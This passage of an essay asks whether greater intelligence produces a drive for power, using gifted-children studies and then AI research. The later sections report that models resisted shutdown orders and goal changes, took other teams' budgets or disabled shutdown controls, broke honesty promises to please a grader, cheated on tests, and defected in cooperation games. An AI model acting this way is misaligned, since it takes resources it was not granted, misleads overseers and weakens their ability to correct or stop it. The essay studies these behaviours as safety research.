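In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began searching California's schools for children in the top 1% for IQ. *The Gifted Child Grows Up* (Terman and Oden, 1947) describes how teachers in grades three to eight named the three brightest children and the youngest child in each class, and assistants tested them. The youngest child was slightly more likely to have a high IQ than the child the teacher named as brightest. Terman's final group had 857 boys and 671 girls, from schools with about a quarter of a million pupils. Most of them took his Stanford-Binet test, and their average IQ was 151.

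Two-thirds of the group earned a bachelor's degree, about ten times the national rate, according to Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000). The group included 97 people with PhDs, 57 with medical degrees and 92 lawyers. In 1954 the men in white-collar jobs had a median salary of $10,556, compared with about $5,800 for white-collar men nationally. One member, Norris Bradbury, directed the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Others worked as policemen, sailors, typists and filing clerks.

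Ability explains only part of this success. About four-fifths of the fathers in the main group had professional, semiprofessional or business jobs. Terman also interfered in his subjects' lives, writing letters of recommendation and helping several get into Stanford.

The women's careers show that a high IQ does little to advance someone whom employers won't promote. Terman and Oden mention highly gifted women working as secretaries and telephone operators. The two researchers thought most women preferred marriage to a career, but many employers at the time also kept women out of senior jobs.

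To learn what else mattered, Terman and Oden had three judges review the records of 730 of the men and choose the 150 who had made the most use of their ability and the 150 who had made the least. The two groups had similar childhood IQs. The successful men tended to come from better-educated families, and they stood out for persistence, self-confidence and drive to achieve. Success may have caused some of these differences, since a good job can make a man more confident. The judges gave little weight to income and none to happiness, so they would have put a contented man in an undemanding job in the less successful group.

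### The laureates Terman missed

Terman's assistants tested William Shockley and Luis Alvarez as boys, but both scored too low to join the group. Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Alvarez won it in 1968. No member of the group won a Nobel Prize. Nautilus's *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* uses the story to argue that IQ is overrated.

But Nobel Prizes are so rare that the story shows very little. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, attribute the lack of laureates in Terman's group to that rarity and to his strict cutoff. Suppose that two of the quarter-million children became laureates, or 1 in 125,000, and that members of Terman's group had 50 times that chance. The expected number of laureates among its 1,528 members would be only 0.6, and the chance of having none would be better than even.

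*Genius Revisited Revisited* makes a similar point about a New York elementary school for gifted children, whose former pupils did well but won no Nobel Prizes. It adds that children with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average as adults, partly because some were lucky on the first test. If childhood and adult scores correlate at .7, a group with an average IQ of 151 in childhood would average about 136 as adults. Some of the children Terman classed as geniuses were probably no more intelligent as adults than their employers.

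### One in a hundred and one in ten thousand

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the 1970s, used a harder test. Its researchers gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, which people usually take about five years later, so that even very able children would rarely get full marks.

Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, followed 1,650 people who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. About four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were attorneys at major firms or organizations. The group had also published 85 books and obtained 681 patents.

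*Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed a smaller group, 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000, to age 38. Vanderbilt University (2014), where the study is now based, reports that about 44% of them had doctorates and that one was an adviser to an American president.

In 2016, Matthew Makel and colleagues checked whether another group did as well. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* covers 259 people Duke University's talent search identified as equally gifted. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, 7.5% had tenure and 9% held patents. Many were senior leaders in major organizations.

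The table compares men from three groups in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at about age 50. The researchers surveyed the first two groups in 2012–13 and the third in 2017–18. The figures for executives include only those at Fortune 500 companies.

| Men at about 50 | Top 1 in 100 | Top 1 in 200 | Top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of men | 707 | 330 | 263 |
| Doctorate | 33% | 40% | 51% |
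| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 4.7% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| At least one patent | 6.8% | 16.7% | 18.6% |
| Top executive at a Fortune 500 company | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Senior government post | 3.0% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Median income | $140,000 | $138,000 | $170,000 |
| Median income of all American men | $51,000 | $51,000 | $56,000 |

Ability still makes a difference at this level. Men in the top 1 in 10,000 were about twice as likely as those in the top 1 in 100 to have tenure, and five times as likely to be top executives. But they earned only slightly more, about 3 times the national median compared with about 2.7 times.

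The abler men were more likely to help run a large company but less likely to hold a senior government post. These are the two kinds of job that bring the most direct power over other people, but the numbers are tiny, with eight executives and two officials in the ablest group. Among women, the share in senior government posts didn't fall with ability, but none of the 71 women in the ablest group was a top executive at a Fortune 500 company.

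The researchers also followed 525 students from leading American doctoral programs in science and engineering. Their abilities were closer to the top 1 in 200 than to the top 1 in 10,000, yet by age 50 about a fifth of them held a prestigious post, the same proportion as in the most able group. Interest in the subject, hard work and good training seem to have made up for a gap of about 17 IQ points.

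Talent searches have also found some people who became extremely powerful. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sergey Brin both went through a Johns Hopkins University program for gifted children, according to Nature (2016). The psychologist Jonathan Wai told the journal that children in the top 1% "really do control our society" because they tend to become the country's eminent scientists, chief executives, judges, senators and billionaires.

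Wai's claim is more convincing as a description of powerful people than of gifted ones. The top 1% of American adults by intelligence number more than two million. Even if every senator and Fortune 500 chief executive were among them, these leaders would make up fewer than 1 in 3,000 of the group.

### What they said they wanted

Many of the gifted people worked long hours. In the 2014 study, men averaged 51 hours a week on their careers and women 40 (Women in Academia Report, *Study Finds That Academically Gifted Men and Women Have Differing Views*, 2014). Medical Xpress (2007) reports that most of the highest achievers at 33 were willing to work more than 65 hours a week. But at 50, a quarter of the women in the top 1 in 10,000 said they wouldn't work even 40 hours a week in their ideal job, compared with less than a tenth of the men.

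When the researchers asked what made life worth living, 68% of the men in the ablest group mentioned family and 18% mentioned work, compared with 75% and 25% of the women. Men cared more than women about a high income, taking risks and having an impact, while women cared more about part-time work and time for friends and community. Both sexes were about equally satisfied with their lives. In *Gifted Men and Women Define Success Differently, 40-Year Study Shows*, David Lubinski told the Association for Psychological Science that participants had become leaders in their professions and were pleased with how their lives had turned out.

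These answers fit LeCun's impression that brilliant people seldom want to be anyone's boss, but most people of ordinary ability would probably also put family first, so comparing the gifted groups with each other is more useful. Among men, 12% of the top 1 in 100 and 18% of the top 1 in 10,000 mentioned work as something that made life worth living. Among women, the shares were 14% and 25%. The most gifted were therefore no less devoted to their work, though people can love their work without wanting to be in charge of others.

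The evidence on the doctoral students is more relevant to power, because the personality questionnaire they filled in at about 25 included dominance among its 37 scales. Both men and women scored highest on creative personality. But *The Work-Life Preferences of Highly Talented Men and Women*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that between 25 and 35, opportunities to lead and merit-based pay became more important to them, while friendships and enjoyment at work became less important.

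This change fits Bostrom's view that people want power as a means. A 25-year-old chemist can do her experiments herself, but ten years later she may need a laboratory, a budget and staff. The change also fits a simpler explanation, that people in their thirties have mortgages and want promotion. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by asking the same people whether they would still want to lead if someone else provided the staff and equipment.

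### Stretching a weak correlation

Among people, ability and dominance correlate at only .11. The correlation would be higher if ability varied more, even if each extra point of ability had the same effect. This is the reverse of range restriction, in which a narrow range weakens a correlation.

If ability and dominance are measured in human standard deviations and related linearly, one extra standard deviation of ability raises expected dominance by *r* standard deviations, where *r* is the correlation between them. Ability then accounts for *r*² of the variance in dominance, and everything else accounts for 1 − *r*².

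Now imagine a population whose ability varies *u* times as much. Ability contributes *r*²*u*² to the variance in dominance, while everything else still contributes 1 − *r*². The total is 1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1). Dividing the spread that comes from ability by the total spread gives the new correlation,

*R* = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)).

With *r* = .11 and *u* = 5, the top of the fraction is .55 and the bottom is about 1.14, so *R* is about .48. The table shows how the correlation grows as the range widens.

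| Spread of ability compared with people's (*u*) | Correlation with dominance | Share of variation | Abler of two random members is more dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .11 | 1% | 54% |
| 2 | .22 | 5% | 57% |
| 5 | .48 | 23% | 66% |
| 10 | .74 | 55% | 77% |

The formula also works for a narrower range. The high-school students in Terman's group who took his written test had IQs with a standard deviation of only about 5. A correlation of .23 between ability and income in the whole population would shrink to less than .1 among them, so it isn't surprising that Terman's most and least successful men had similar IQs. Concluding from these men that intelligence hardly matters would be like watching one team of tall basketball players and concluding that height hardly matters in the sport.

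The effect of each point of ability is the same in both cases, even though a correlation of .48 sounds much more alarming than .11. A mind ten standard deviations above the human average in ability would have an expected dominance 10 × .11 = 1.1 standard deviations above average. About one person in seven is at least that dominant. At 50 standard deviations, the expected dominance would be 5.5 standard deviations above average, which only about 1 person in 50 million would reach if dominance followed a bell curve.

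Among people, intelligence correlates more strongly with gaining power than with seeking it. In a population where ability varied five times as much as it does among people, the correlation with income would rise from .23 to .76. The abler of two randomly chosen members would then earn more about 78% of the time, compared with 57% among people.

These calculations depend on two assumptions. One is that the straight line continues. A relationship can become steeper, as the one between height and playing in the National Basketball Association does. The journalist David Epstein estimated that about 5 in a million American men between 6 feet and 6 feet 2 inches tall play in the league, compared with 17% of those who are 7 feet tall. Height and being in the league correlate at only about .01 across all men of playing age, because almost none of them play in it. A relationship can also flatten,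 as the one between ability and pay does among top earners in Sweden but not in Finland.

The other assumption is that everything else affects dominance as much in AI systems as it does in people. Upbringing, temperament and luck make equally clever people differ in dominance. Copies of one AI system might hardly differ, while systems from different companies might differ more than people do. Either would change *R*, even if the relationship were still a straight line.

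Nobody can check these assumptions beyond the human range, because there is nobody there to test. On a bell curve, for example, only about 1 person in 10²³ would have an IQ of 250. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so saying that a machine has an IQ of 250 doesn't tell us what it can do.

### From the dullest person to Einstein

How far we have to extrapolate from these results depends on how much of the range of possible minds humans cover. Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* that they cover very little of it. He thinks a village idiot and Einstein would be almost at the same point on a scale that also included mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, although people usually picture them at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence.

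His argument is partly biological. All healthy people have brains with the same basic design, since they belong to one species, and even a very dull person can usually speak, plan a trip and understand what somebody else wants. A chimpanzee can do far less of this. People notice the differences between one another because they deal with them every day, just as a sheep farmer can tell his sheep apart when a visitor can't.

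If Yudkowsky is right, AI could seem stupid for a long time and then go very quickly from the level of the least intelligent person to Einstein's. The careers of gifted people would also be poor evidence about superintelligence, because the differences in intelligence between people would be too small to show the effects of a much larger difference.

Grace replies that the human range looks wide on tasks with a good scoring system, such as chess. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent. A beginner might be rated 800, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, a gap that implies odds of more than 100,000 to 1. The best chess programs are rated around 3600, so Carlsen is only about half as far below them as he is above an ordinary club player rated 1500. The comparison is rough, because programs get their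 ratings mostly by playing each other.

Yudkowsky could answer that Carlsen has spent tens of thousands of hours on chess, and that much of the gap between him and a beginner comes from practice. Both could be right, because human brains can differ little in design while people differ enormously in what they can do. Performance is the better guide to what an AI could achieve, while the similarity of human brains matters more for judging how much work it takes to build a better mind.

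### How fast AI has crossed the range

If the human range is narrow, AI should cross it quickly. The record is mixed, as these three cases show:

- **Chess:** The program Mac Hack played in tournaments against weak amateurs in 1967. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 30 years later.
- **Competitive programming:** In February 2022, DeepMind reported that its AlphaCode system performed about as well as the median contestant. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals for university teams, which no human team managed.
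- **Competition mathematics:** When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released a test called MATH in 2021, the best model they tried got about 7% right. A doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% in September 2024.

In mathematics, AI took little more than two years to go from slightly above the doctoral student to above the gold medalist. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by 2026 AI was solving research problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve.

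The recent cases fit Yudkowsky's picture better, while chess fits Grace's. But the number of years AI takes to cross the human range is a poor measure of how wide that range is, because it also depends on how much effort people put in. A few researchers with slow computers worked on chess in the 1970s, whereas companies spent billions of dollars on the systems that learned to program. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero went from random moves to beating the best existing chess program after a few hours of training, although the human range in chess was no narrower than in 1967.

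The width of the human range also depends on the task. In mental arithmetic, the fastest person alive is perhaps a hundred times as fast as a slow one, but an ordinary laptop is billions of times as fast as either, so all humans are near the bottom of the scale. In noughts and crosses, any careful adult plays perfectly, so no machine can do better.

Nobody has a rating system for skill at gaining power, which draws on planning, persuasion, technical skill and judging whom to trust. People may be close to the limit of what is possible in some of these and far from it in others. However clever a negotiator is, she can't get more from the other side than it is willing to give up, but she might find a deal that nobody else had thought of. The chess ratings are therefore weak evidence that the human range is wide in the skills that matter most for this debate.

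### Inferences that hold either way

The gifted groups show that great ability can exist without much desire to rule, whether the human range is wide or narrow. A single mathematician in the top 1 in 10,000 who wants interesting work and time with her children is enough to refute any claim that intelligence must produce a desire for power as an end in itself, so we don't need to extrapolate.

People of similar ability can end up with very different amounts of power. In Terman's group, the successful men differed from the rest more in drive and family background than in IQ. If two AI systems are about equally capable, their goals and resources should likewise predict which will gain power better than a small difference in ability would.

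One more standard deviation of ability makes little difference to how dominant people are, so a machine slightly more able than the most able person shouldn't be much more inclined to seek power for that reason alone. This inference holds only close to the human range. AI might stay in this region for some time if the human range is wide, but if it is narrow, AI could leave the region soon after reaching it, and a small effect per step could add up over many steps.

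The observation that brilliant people don't run the world is a fair reason to doubt that a machine as clever as they are would run it, but a poor reason to doubt that a far cleverer one could. A difference of 30 IQ points may be tiny compared with the gap between that machine and us. The human evidence also doesn't prove that such a machine would succeed in gaining power, because the benefits of ability could level off.

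We can also learn little from human variation about agents that pursue their goals more consistently than people do. Grace imagines a range from a thermostat to an agent that takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep a room at 68 degrees, even if that means buying up research or building a mining empire. She thinks humans might not be very far along it. A gifted chemist who could run her department may not try to, because she is tired, likes her colleagues or never thought of applying. Making her cleverer wouldn't necessarily change that, but a machine could be both cleverer and more single-minded than she is.

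## Are people, firms and animals a fair comparison for AI?

Both sides appeal to people and animals when the evidence helps them, and say AI is different when it doesn't. LeCun cites Einstein's lack of power, but also says that human ambition comes from a history AI doesn't share. Yudkowsky and Soares cite what people do to orangutans' forests, while others with the same worry dismiss the examples of contented geniuses and peaceful rich states because they depend on conditions AI won't face. Researchers can now test AI systems directly, and so far a model's behavior seems to depend more on how a company trained it than on how capable it is.

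### Which causes carry over

If people are a poor guide to AI's ambition because they evolved, they are a poor guide to its restraint for the same reason. Those who worry about AI give several reasons why human restraint may not carry over to it. People evolved to feel sympathy. They are about equally strong, so someone who grabs too much soon meets others who can stop him. They also die, so even the most successful dictator has only a few decades to gather power.

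The point about equal strength is the most convincing of these. A model trained on millions of novels and letters has at least learned what sympathy looks like, whether or not it has any. Companies replace their models often, so a model's working life may be much shorter than a politician's, although its copies could in principle run forever. An agent that expected to last would have more reason to accumulate wealth, because the wealth would have more time to grow.

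To judge each comparison, it helps to ask what caused the pattern in people or animals and whether AI has the same cause. Testosterone makes male elephants fight, for example, but AI systems have no testosterone. The threshold for cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, applies as much to a program that maximizes its points as to a student. Carlsmith's argument depends least on the comparison because it is based on how useful power is. Even when AI shares a cause with people, the effect could be much larger in AI if its abilities far exceed human abilities.

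AI does share some important causes of behaviour with people. Language models learn from human writing and pick up human habits from it. For example, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o discounts delayed money much as people do, steeply over the first months and more slowly after that. The paper also found that more capable models have more similar preferences, perhaps because they all learn from much the same text.

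Companies then train their models with rewards, which strengthen whatever behavior scores well. This weakens Zador and LeCun's point about natural selection, because training could strengthen a tendency to seek power if it raised scores, even if nobody intended it. But the company chooses what to reward, so training is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection.

AI systems also operate inside companies, which are subject to the courts and lose customers when a product goes wrong. A company that rewards its AI for growth may give it much the same reason to expand that a manager has when their pay rises with sales.

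The table lists differences that could leave an AI with more or less power than an equally able person.

| Difference | Towards more power | Towards less power |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | One trained model can do the work of thousands of people | The copies share the same flaws, and may not cooperate |
| Speed | It can act before people notice | Courts, factories and elections still move at human speed |
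| Legal standing | It can act through a person or firm that has rights | It can't own property, vote or hold office |
| Cost of expansion | Another copy needs no childhood or schooling | It needs chips and electricity, which other people control |
| Punishment | Prison and shame may mean nothing to it | Its owner can retrain it or switch it off, as long as it can't prevent this |

Most of the entries on the right depend on people keeping control of hardware and the law. These restraints could hold an AI back for a long time, but would do little against one that had already escaped that control.

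### Are smarter things more single-minded?

People who argue that AI will seek power usually assume it will pursue its goals consistently. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, tested this assumption in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the only study to compare animals, people, institutions and AI models directly.

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up a list of 60 things, with one naming AI models, one non-human organisms, one well-known people and one institutions. Five scientists then ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed set of goals explains what the thing does. Nobody ranked the list by both qualities or knew what he expected to find.

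The smarter something seemed to one group, the less coherent it seemed to the other, and this held among living creatures, institutions and AI models. The models also seemed far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this gap, because extra intelligence persists in animals only if they use it to survive and reproduce. He concludes that a superintelligent AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to single-mindedly pursue the wrong goal.

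He called the survey a pilot, and it has weaknesses. The raters all knew him and had similar training. They agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not have been judging the same thing when they rated coherence. At least one put every institution above every individual person, not knowing how else to compare them. The raters may also have mistaken plans they couldn't follow for a lack of plans. A crow, for example, may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand less of what it does.

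A more basic objection is that an agent can be incoherent and still gain a lot of power. Sohl-Dickstein himself points out that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its ability multiplied by the share of that ability it uses coherently. For example, an agent with 10 units of ability that uses 80% of them coherently has an effective ability of 8, while one with 100 units that uses 30% coherently has an effective ability of 30. In the survey, people seemed less coherent than simpler animals, but they control far more of the planet.

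### Consistent and inconsistent errors

In 2026, Sohl-Dickstein and others replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into a consistent part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance.

A clock that is always ten minutes slow has the same squared error, 100, as one that is ten minutes slow half the time and ten minutes fast the other half. The first clock's error is all bias, and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the first clock and 1 for the second. An AI that reliably pursued the wrong goal would have low incoherence, like the first clock.

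Each model usually attempted the same problem at least 30 times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, and the problems included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that errors became less consistent on every kind of task as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder problems take longer, but errors were also less consistent in longer attempts at the same problem than in shorter ones.

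The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, they improved faster at identifying that point than at reaching it reliably.

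Inconsistency matters for power-seeking because taking over anything large would require many steps. If a plan has 100 steps, each with a 2% chance of going wrong, and any mistake ruins it, the plan has a 13% chance of success. Cutting the chance of a mistake at each step to 0.1% raises the chance of success to 90%. Success therefore depends on how often a model makes mistakes, which the measure of incoherence doesn't capture.

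This is close to the main complaint in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an online critique. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of .10 and a variance of .10, and a larger one has .01 and .03. Incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, although both kinds of error are much smaller in the larger model. The critique also points out that incoherence fell with size in another family of models, Gemma 3, on four of the five groups of questions. Other critics object that a hypothesis unrelated to the models could explain the results, or that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

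In a reply written on their behalf, the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. In their revised summary, they call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein still expects measured trends in errors to be a better guide than thought experiments to how superintelligent systems will behave.

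The experiments are also weak evidence about ambition because every problem used to measure bias had a known right answer, so the method can't detect a goal that nobody thought to test for. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if a company rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

### What models say they prefer

Mazeika and colleagues studied preferences instead of errors, and found that more capable models were more consistent. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which outcome each model preferred. Weaker models sometimes preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. This doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, since a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make erratic mistakes in a long task.

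Mazeika and colleagues also scored the outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and compared these scores with the models' preferences. Models moderately favored power that didn't involve coercion, and this preference didn't change with capability, as measured by a test of general knowledge. More capable models were more averse to coercive power, though a few capable ones still favored it. But more capable models were also less willing to have their values changed, which fits Omohundro's argument that an agent will protect its goals.

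These are answers to questions, and companies train models to give acceptable answers. A model could answer that it dislikes coercion because that answer scored well in training. Results from earlier questionnaires were less reassuring. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and others reported in 2023 that larger models expressed a stronger wish to preserve their goals, and that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown.

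### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Models also make choices in games. In a public goods game, each player either keeps some money or puts it in a shared pot, which grows before everyone gets an equal share. If four players start with $100 each and the pot doubles, they each end up with $200 when all contribute, but a player who keeps her $100 while the others contribute ends up with $250.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared how ordinary models and models designed to reason at length before answering played this game. Each model played 100 separate one-round games.

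| Company | Contributions without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 99 of 100 | 93 of 100 |

Reasoning itself seems to reduce cooperation. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through 15 reasoning steps before choosing, it contributed only 33% of the time. They compare this with research suggesting that people cooperate by intuition and become greedier when they reflect, though psychologists dispute those findings.

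In a repeated version of the game, groups of four copies of o1 cooperated only about 20% of the time and earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o. But among students, groups with higher test scores cooperated more in repeated games.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, also had models play repeatedly, with seven copies of a model playing 15 rounds. In each round, a copy could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. o1-mini contributed a quarter of its money or less in 69% of cases and o1-preview in 51%, but the four ordinary models never did. o3-mini showed no simple trend, with a rate of 7% at the lowest reasoning setting, zero at the middle one and 30% at the highest.

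Keeping your own money is different from seeking power over others. In Li and Shirado's experiments, o1 also paid to punish selfish players less often than GPT-4o did, so it made less use of a way to control them. The reasoning models may also have treated the game as an economics exercise, in which keeping the money is the textbook answer. In one trial, GPT-4o's own list of reasoning steps included ensuring self-interest, although the game didn't require it.

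The games are more informative about copies. Copies of o1 failed to cooperate even with each other, though one reason to fear AI is that thousands of copies might act as one. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) put ten copies of a model to work on tasks where a copy lost nothing by helping another. Copies of o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while copies of the less capable o3-mini achieved 50%. Across eight models, capability and success correlated at .16, but chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 71% of the time.

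*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that the company that trained a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. Anthropic's four leading models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so 1.5% to 6.3% of the time. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that overall cooperation rates varied less among reasoning models than among ordinary ones, and that reasoning models' choices depended more on the other player's strategy. This makes them seem more like the able students than like the free-riding models of 2025.

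### Learning to please the grader

Games are weak evidence about which goals models learn in training. Companies train reasoning models partly on problems that an automatic grader scores. A model that tries to help its user and one that only tries to score well behave alike as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

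The experiment worked as follows:

1. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training.
2. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. A second copy learned the reverse.
3. They gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

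The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In 14 other coding tests, o3 also increasingly did what the grader rewards over what users and developers wanted.

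This is the best evidence so far that training for capability can change what a model pursues. Training on reward may create a consistent motive that no one asked for, as Hägele and colleagues feared. But seeking a grader's approval isn't yet seeking power, and it can keep a model obedient as long as the grader rewards the right things. The danger is that such a model might try to take control of the grading, or behave differently once nobody is grading it. A model could also please its grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its values, and the experiment doesn't show which motive is at work.

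The experiment also can't separate the effects of capability from those of training, since the late version had more of both. It covers one line of models on a narrow set of tasks, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released had safety training. Still, newer models can behave similarly. Højmark and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model in one of the test setups used by METR, an organization that tests AI systems.

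### Giving models a chance to take more

The most direct tests let models act. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system and counted actions that gained access, resources or protection from shutdown beyond what the task required. Each model did 400 tasks. The table covers five of the seven models.

| Model | Tasks completed | Power-seeking | Resistance to a change of goal (average score) |
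|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75–81% | 1.0% | .71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57–75% | 1.5% | .34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42–44% | 0.8% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 31–43% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20–38% | 0.3% | .03 |

The two most successful models sought power slightly more often than the other three, but the differences amount to a few tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of all seven, at 5.6%, partly because it imagined it had to start the next task in the queue. Threatening to terminate models that did badly did not raise the overall rate, although we would expect it to if models seek power to preserve themselves.

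The refusals in the last column are more striking. During some tasks, the researchers sent a security alert, with the right code, ordering the model to stop. Opus 4.6 refused in 60% to 70% of runs, and GPT-5.2 in about 40%. Azarm and colleagues did not count these refusals as power-seeking. Opus's stated reason was that an attacker could have stolen the code, which is a reasonable suspicion for a system administrator, so the abler models may just have been more alert to tricks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that avoiding shutdown may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. But whatever its motive, a model is hard to control if it can always find a good reason not to stop.

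In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether the usefulness of an action affects whether models take it. They gave ten models office-like tasks with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs.

When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in 0.5% if it didn't. When the rules forbade it, blocking the official route raised the rate from 2% to 18%. Telling models that the stakes were critical made no difference. The experiment resembles the test proposed earlier for people, in which they could buy control that was sometimes useless. The results fit Bostrom's view that agents seek power as a means to other goals, because the models took the shortcut more often when it was useful.

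More capable models weren't more likely to take the shortcut, however. In one task, cloud services were about to slow down because the budget was 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the most capable models in the test, took no shortcuts, forbidden or permitted, in 168 runs each.

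These tasks were short and offered little to gain, so they can't show what a model would do over months or with a chance of lasting control. A model might also behave well because it suspects a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such suspicion in only 11 runs, but it need not appear in a model's output.

Two Google models accounted for two-thirds of the shortcuts. The smaller, Gemini 3 Flash, took them in 17.3% of runs and the larger, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 16.7%, while no other company's model exceeded 6.5%. With so few models, this could be a coincidence, but it matches the results on cooperation, where the company that trained a model also mattered more than the model's size.
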